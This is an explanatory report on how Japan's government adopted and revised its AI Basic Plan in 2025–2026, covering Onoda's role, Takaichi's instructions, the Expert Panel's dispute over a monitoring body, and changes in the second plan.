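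The October 2026 working group has a broader mandate. According to 日本時事新聞, its founding document refers to growing concern that powerful AI could seriously endanger people's lives through misuse or unexpected behavior.

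## What did the AI Strategic Headquarters do, and why did Onoda call the plan a starting point?

The Headquarters approved the first plan and divided up the work of carrying it out, but officials and the Expert Panel had already settled the text. Onoda called adoption a starting point because there was still more to discuss about how AI should reshape Japanese industry and what kinds of AI skills the country needed. The second plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, made more progress on skills than on industry.

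### The decisions of 19 and 23 December

The Headquarters met on 19 December 2025 from 10:20 to 10:30 a.m. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Onoda explained the agenda, and the ministers approved the plan and the Guideline as drafted. The minutes also contain remarks by 12 ministers, a deputy minister and Takaichi. The remarks total about 6,000 Japanese characters and would take 15 to 20 minutes to read aloud, so some ministers probably submitted theirs in writing.

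Most of them described their own ministries' programs. Shinjiro Koizumi, the defense minister, spoke about AI in command systems and unmanned craft. Jiro Akama, who oversaw the police, said officers were using AI to find posts that recruit people to commit crimes. Hitoshi Kikawada, the minister for children's policy, mentioned work on detecting suicide risk in children early, and AI matchmaking at marriage centers run by local governments. The minutes do not record anyone asking for a change to the plan. The plan assigns its measures to particular ministries, and with these remarks the ministers were accepting their share in front of the prime minister.

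Takaichi then gave seven instructions:

1. Government staff should make full use of Gennai, the Digital Agency's generative AI tool, which more than 100,000 of them would get from May 2026.
2. Onoda and Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, should build up AISI.
3. Akazawa should work with companies on a Japanese foundation model for robots and other physical AI.
4. Ministries should use the 400 billion yen or more for AI in the latest economic package to develop services that address social problems, and then offer them abroad.
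5. Japan should host an international AI summit as early as possible.
6. Ministers should press the companies in their sectors to invest, with more than 1 trillion yen of government money and new tax breaks as encouragement.
7. Onoda should start carrying out the plan at once and expand it by summer 2026. The new version should include a roadmap for public and private investment, covering investment targets, reform of rules and institutions, training and data.

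The last instruction, to revise the plan, gave Onoda about half a year to settle questions that the first plan had left open. It got little attention at the time. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025) led with the summit and did not mention the instruction.

The Cabinet adopted the plan four days later, in a 16-minute meeting. It was one of 11 general items, and ministers also had to approve 69 answers to written questions from Diet members. The Prime Minister's Office's *閣議及び閣僚懇談会議事録* (2025) shows that Kei Sato, a deputy chief cabinet secretary, introduced the plan in two short sentences. Kikawada and the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, each spoke about a different strategy on the agenda. Onoda was present but probably did not speak, because the minutes, unlike those of the Headquarters, list remarks by speaker and include none from her. Japanese ministers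 usually take questions from reporters after Cabinet meetings, and Onoda may have discussed the plan then.

### What could Onoda decide?

The Cabinet Office secretariat drafted the plan, with comments from the Expert Panel and the public. On 5 December the panel left the final wording to Yutaka Matsuo, and he and the officials could still change the text for the next two weeks. Ministries had a chance to object at a lower level before the plan reached the Headquarters, and officials from more than a dozen of them had attended the panel's meeting as observers.

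The Headquarters normally worked this way. At its first meeting, in September 2025, Minoru Kiuchi explained the agenda and the ministers approved the items as drafted. The Cabinet Office's minutes of 10 July 2026 describe another ten-minute meeting, at which Onoda explained the second plan and the ministers approved it unchanged. Again, the minutes do not quote Onoda.

Onoda could influence the text earlier, through the secretariat and at the panel's meetings, but there is little direct evidence of how much she did so. Takaichi's instructions covered the funding, the size of AISI and the deadline for revision. Other ministers also controlled many of the measures. In the Japanese text of the second plan, the Digital Agency leads on Gennai, the industry ministry leads on robotics, and the education ministry is responsible for the next national supercomputer. The Cabinet Office leads on AISI,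 the review of the AI Promotion Act, strategies for particular sectors and the AI summit. Onoda's post therefore gave her more say over rules and coordination than over the largest technology programs.

### The dispute over a monitoring body

The government also needed someone to check whether the plan was working. On 5 December the Expert Panel disagreed about who that should be.

According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Yoshihiro Kawahara wanted the separate body he proposed to monitor policy, set benchmarks and act as a think tank. Good indicators are hard to choose because AI affects so many fields, and Kawahara thought choosing them needed sustained work as well as meetings of experts.

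Akiko Murakami, the head of AISI, agreed that monitoring was important but opposed any new organization. She wanted existing ministries to coordinate better and avoid duplicating AISI's work. Murakami had an institutional interest in the matter, but a new body would have had to recruit from the same small pool of people as AISI. Ren Ito of Sakana AI was open to giving AISI work beyond safety, but first wanted a proper discussion of which functions it should take on.

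Onoda's closing remarks, as the minutes summarize them, did not take a side. When the panel met again on 9 April 2026, several members asked for stronger central coordination. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回） 議事概要* (2026) records Murakami calling for a permanent command function that would be built around people who understand both technology and law and would draw on AISI's findings. Miho Naganuma of NEC wanted the government to strengthen both the Cabinet Office's AI office and AISI. Naoto Ikegai proposed a government-wide system for collecting information on technology, business and regulation in Japan and abroad.

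The second plan mostly builds on existing bodies, as Murakami had wanted. It provides for a stronger secretariat for the Headquarters and a council of industry, academia and government to follow developments in AI. The Headquarters is also to collect information on technical trends, incidents and evaluations, which is close to Ikegai's proposal. The plan's measures do not include Kawahara's think tank.

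The July text adds one new unit, an "AI and digital reform" team in the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that coordinates policy across ministries for the prime minister and the Cabinet. It also reorganizes the existing council on digital reform, which the June draft had assigned to review laws and guidelines. Both the team and the Headquarters now have "overall coordination" among their tasks, so the duplication that worried Murakami could still happen.

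### What Onoda meant by a starting point

At the end of the panel's meeting on 5 December, Onoda said that the government aimed to finish the plan and the Guideline by the end of the year, but that drawing them up was only a starting point. With the debate on Japan's growth strategy ahead, she said, the panel would have to keep discussing what an industrial structure built around AI should look like and what AI talent should mean in practice.

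The plan was partly a starting point by design, since officials had intended from the first outline to revise it every year. But Onoda also named AI talent and industry as unfinished subjects, and the panel had just been discussing both. Masaya Mori of Hakuhodo DY thought the usual definition of AI talent, centered on engineers and data scientists, should also include sales staff, office workers and creative professionals. Atsushi Okada argued that a target for the number of people trained would not show whether they ended up in useful jobs. Ito pointed out that Japan had a smaller presence than South Korea at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. On industry, Naganuma wanted policies to encourage structural change and make Japanese companies more competitive.

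By 9 April, Onoda was telling the panel that full-scale discussion of a revision had "already" begun. She thanked members for their advice on investment targets, institutional reform, training and data strategy, the four subjects in Takaichi's instruction, in the same order. She added AISI and *ningenryoku* ("people skills and humanness" in the official translation), which includes creativity, judgment and communication.

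Onoda also reported on progress in the roughly three months since the plan was adopted. A trial of Gennai had started. The government was working out the details of public and private investment in physical AI and in "vertical AI", meaning systems built for a particular field or industry. It had asked the public which rules were getting in the way of AI, and it was strengthening AISI. The minutes contain no figures for results.

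Onoda had become more specific about skills. She said "AI implementation" workers, who understand both AI and the workplace that will use it, were especially important. Kawahara told the same meeting that work on classifying AI talent had also found this group extremely important. Onoda also mentioned support for small firms and for farming, which she had raised the previous November.

### A consultation of less than a week

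The Headquarters discussed a draft of the second plan at its fourth meeting, and the government asked for public comments in June. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business association, complained in its 23 June submission, *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), that it had been given less than a week to respond. It accepted that the consultation was voluntary, but thought this was far too short for a plan with such wide effects and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the Guideline.

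The timetable supports the complaint. The English version of the draft is dated 19 June, and on 26 June the Expert Panel met, with Onoda present, to discuss a revised version. That left officials very little time to consider detailed objections. The association submitted 25 comments. Onoda had promised in April to revise the plan quickly, and this problem could recur with each annual revision.

At least one change to the draft corresponds to a comment from the association. The draft's Japanese term for the technology behind AI agents literally meant "autonomously acting AI", with "Agentic AI" in brackets. The association objected that the English term had no settled definition and preferred "Autonomous AI". The drafters instead removed the mismatch by changing the Japanese to match "agentic", though someone else may have asked for that change.

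The association made a more substantial request, that the plan promise to reform government purchasing. It supported the idea that government should be an early customer for AI, but said start-ups found it hard to sell to government because public buyers asked for long track records and worked with single-year budgets. The measure on government purchasing has the same wording in the approved text as in the draft.

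### What changed in the second plan

The second plan has the same four chapters and four policies as the first. It also keeps the goal of becoming the most AI-friendly country and the principle of promoting innovation while managing risk. The table shows some of the differences.

| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | Reviving Japan through trustworthy AI | "Japan AI Transformation", a stronger and more prosperous nation |
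| "Most AI-friendly country" | In the heading of the first chapter | In the text only |
| "Counter-offensive" | "Now is the time" for one | Already under way |
| AI agents | A technology to adopt and study | The main reason for revising the strategy |
| Investment | No overall sum | Estimates to fiscal 2040, in a footnote |
| AISI | Double the staff immediately | More staff, without a figure |

The largest addition is "AI transformation", or AX, which means rethinking how organizations make decisions and do their work on the assumption that they will use AI. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) gives the rapid spread of agentic AI as the reason. It also acknowledges that by 2025 the gaps between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened.

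Another prominent idea is "AI Sovereignty", the ability to choose and run AI without relying too much on any one country or company. This goal became more ambitious late in the process. The Cabinet Office's English draft of 19 June called for more autonomy in computing, data platforms and applications. The July version added AI models and promised autonomy for the whole system "from minerals to software".

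Some of the disputed language from 2025 survived. "Counter-offensive" now appears in the account of what the first plan started, and it appears in the English version as "recovery push". The "path to victory" that Yuko Harayama disliked is still in a heading, as "Japan's Winning Strategy".

One of Takaichi's December instructions was to set up Gennai for 100,000 government employees. According to the second plan, the government had set it up for 180,000. That figure does not measure how often they use it.

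### How far the second plan settled Onoda's two subjects

The second plan sorts AI talent into five types:

- **Proper users** have basic AI literacy. Every citizen should aim for this level.
- **Researchers and developers** create the technology.
- **Implementers** fit AI to a particular workplace.
- **Governance specialists** write and run the rules that keep AI safe.
- **Innovators** use AI to change the economy or solve social problems.

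This largely provides the definition Onoda had asked for, but it is in a footnote, and the plan leaves industry's talent needs to a later study. The plan would train implementers partly through problem-solving competitions. The Japan Association of New Economy, which saw a shortage of implementers as the biggest bottleneck in spreading AI, had asked for on-the-job training, secondments and joint projects with universities.

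The plan is much vaguer on industrial structure. It names the kinds of AI Japan should concentrate on and says that combining them with existing industries will produce a new structure, but it does not say which industries would grow or shrink. The measures include tracking how companies use AI, studying its effect on jobs and encouraging AI businesses to set up in Japan. 日本時事新聞 reported that the Expert Panel was still looking at a tentative picture of AX in 2030 in October.

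The investment roadmap is also incomplete. A footnote gives expected public and private investment up to fiscal 2040 of 23.1 trillion yen for vertical AI, 10.5 trillion for physical AI and 68 trillion for the core semiconductors in machines that use physical AI. If the categories do not overlap, the total is about 102 trillion yen, two-thirds of it for chips. The figures come from the government's growth strategy meetings in June. The footnote does not separate public money from private or set any milestones before 2040, so it would be hard to tell in 2028 whether Japan was on course. For measuring overall progress, the Cabinet Office promises only "appropriate benchmarks and KPIs" in its *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026).

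The sector strategies, which cover areas such as drug development, health and care, and policing, may provide more detail. They were at the interim stage when the Headquarters discussed them on 10 July. Takaichi told Onoda to lead efforts to make them concrete, and to arrange the AI summit with other countries as soon as possible. Onoda had about ten weeks to work on both before Toshiharu Furukawa took over AI strategy.
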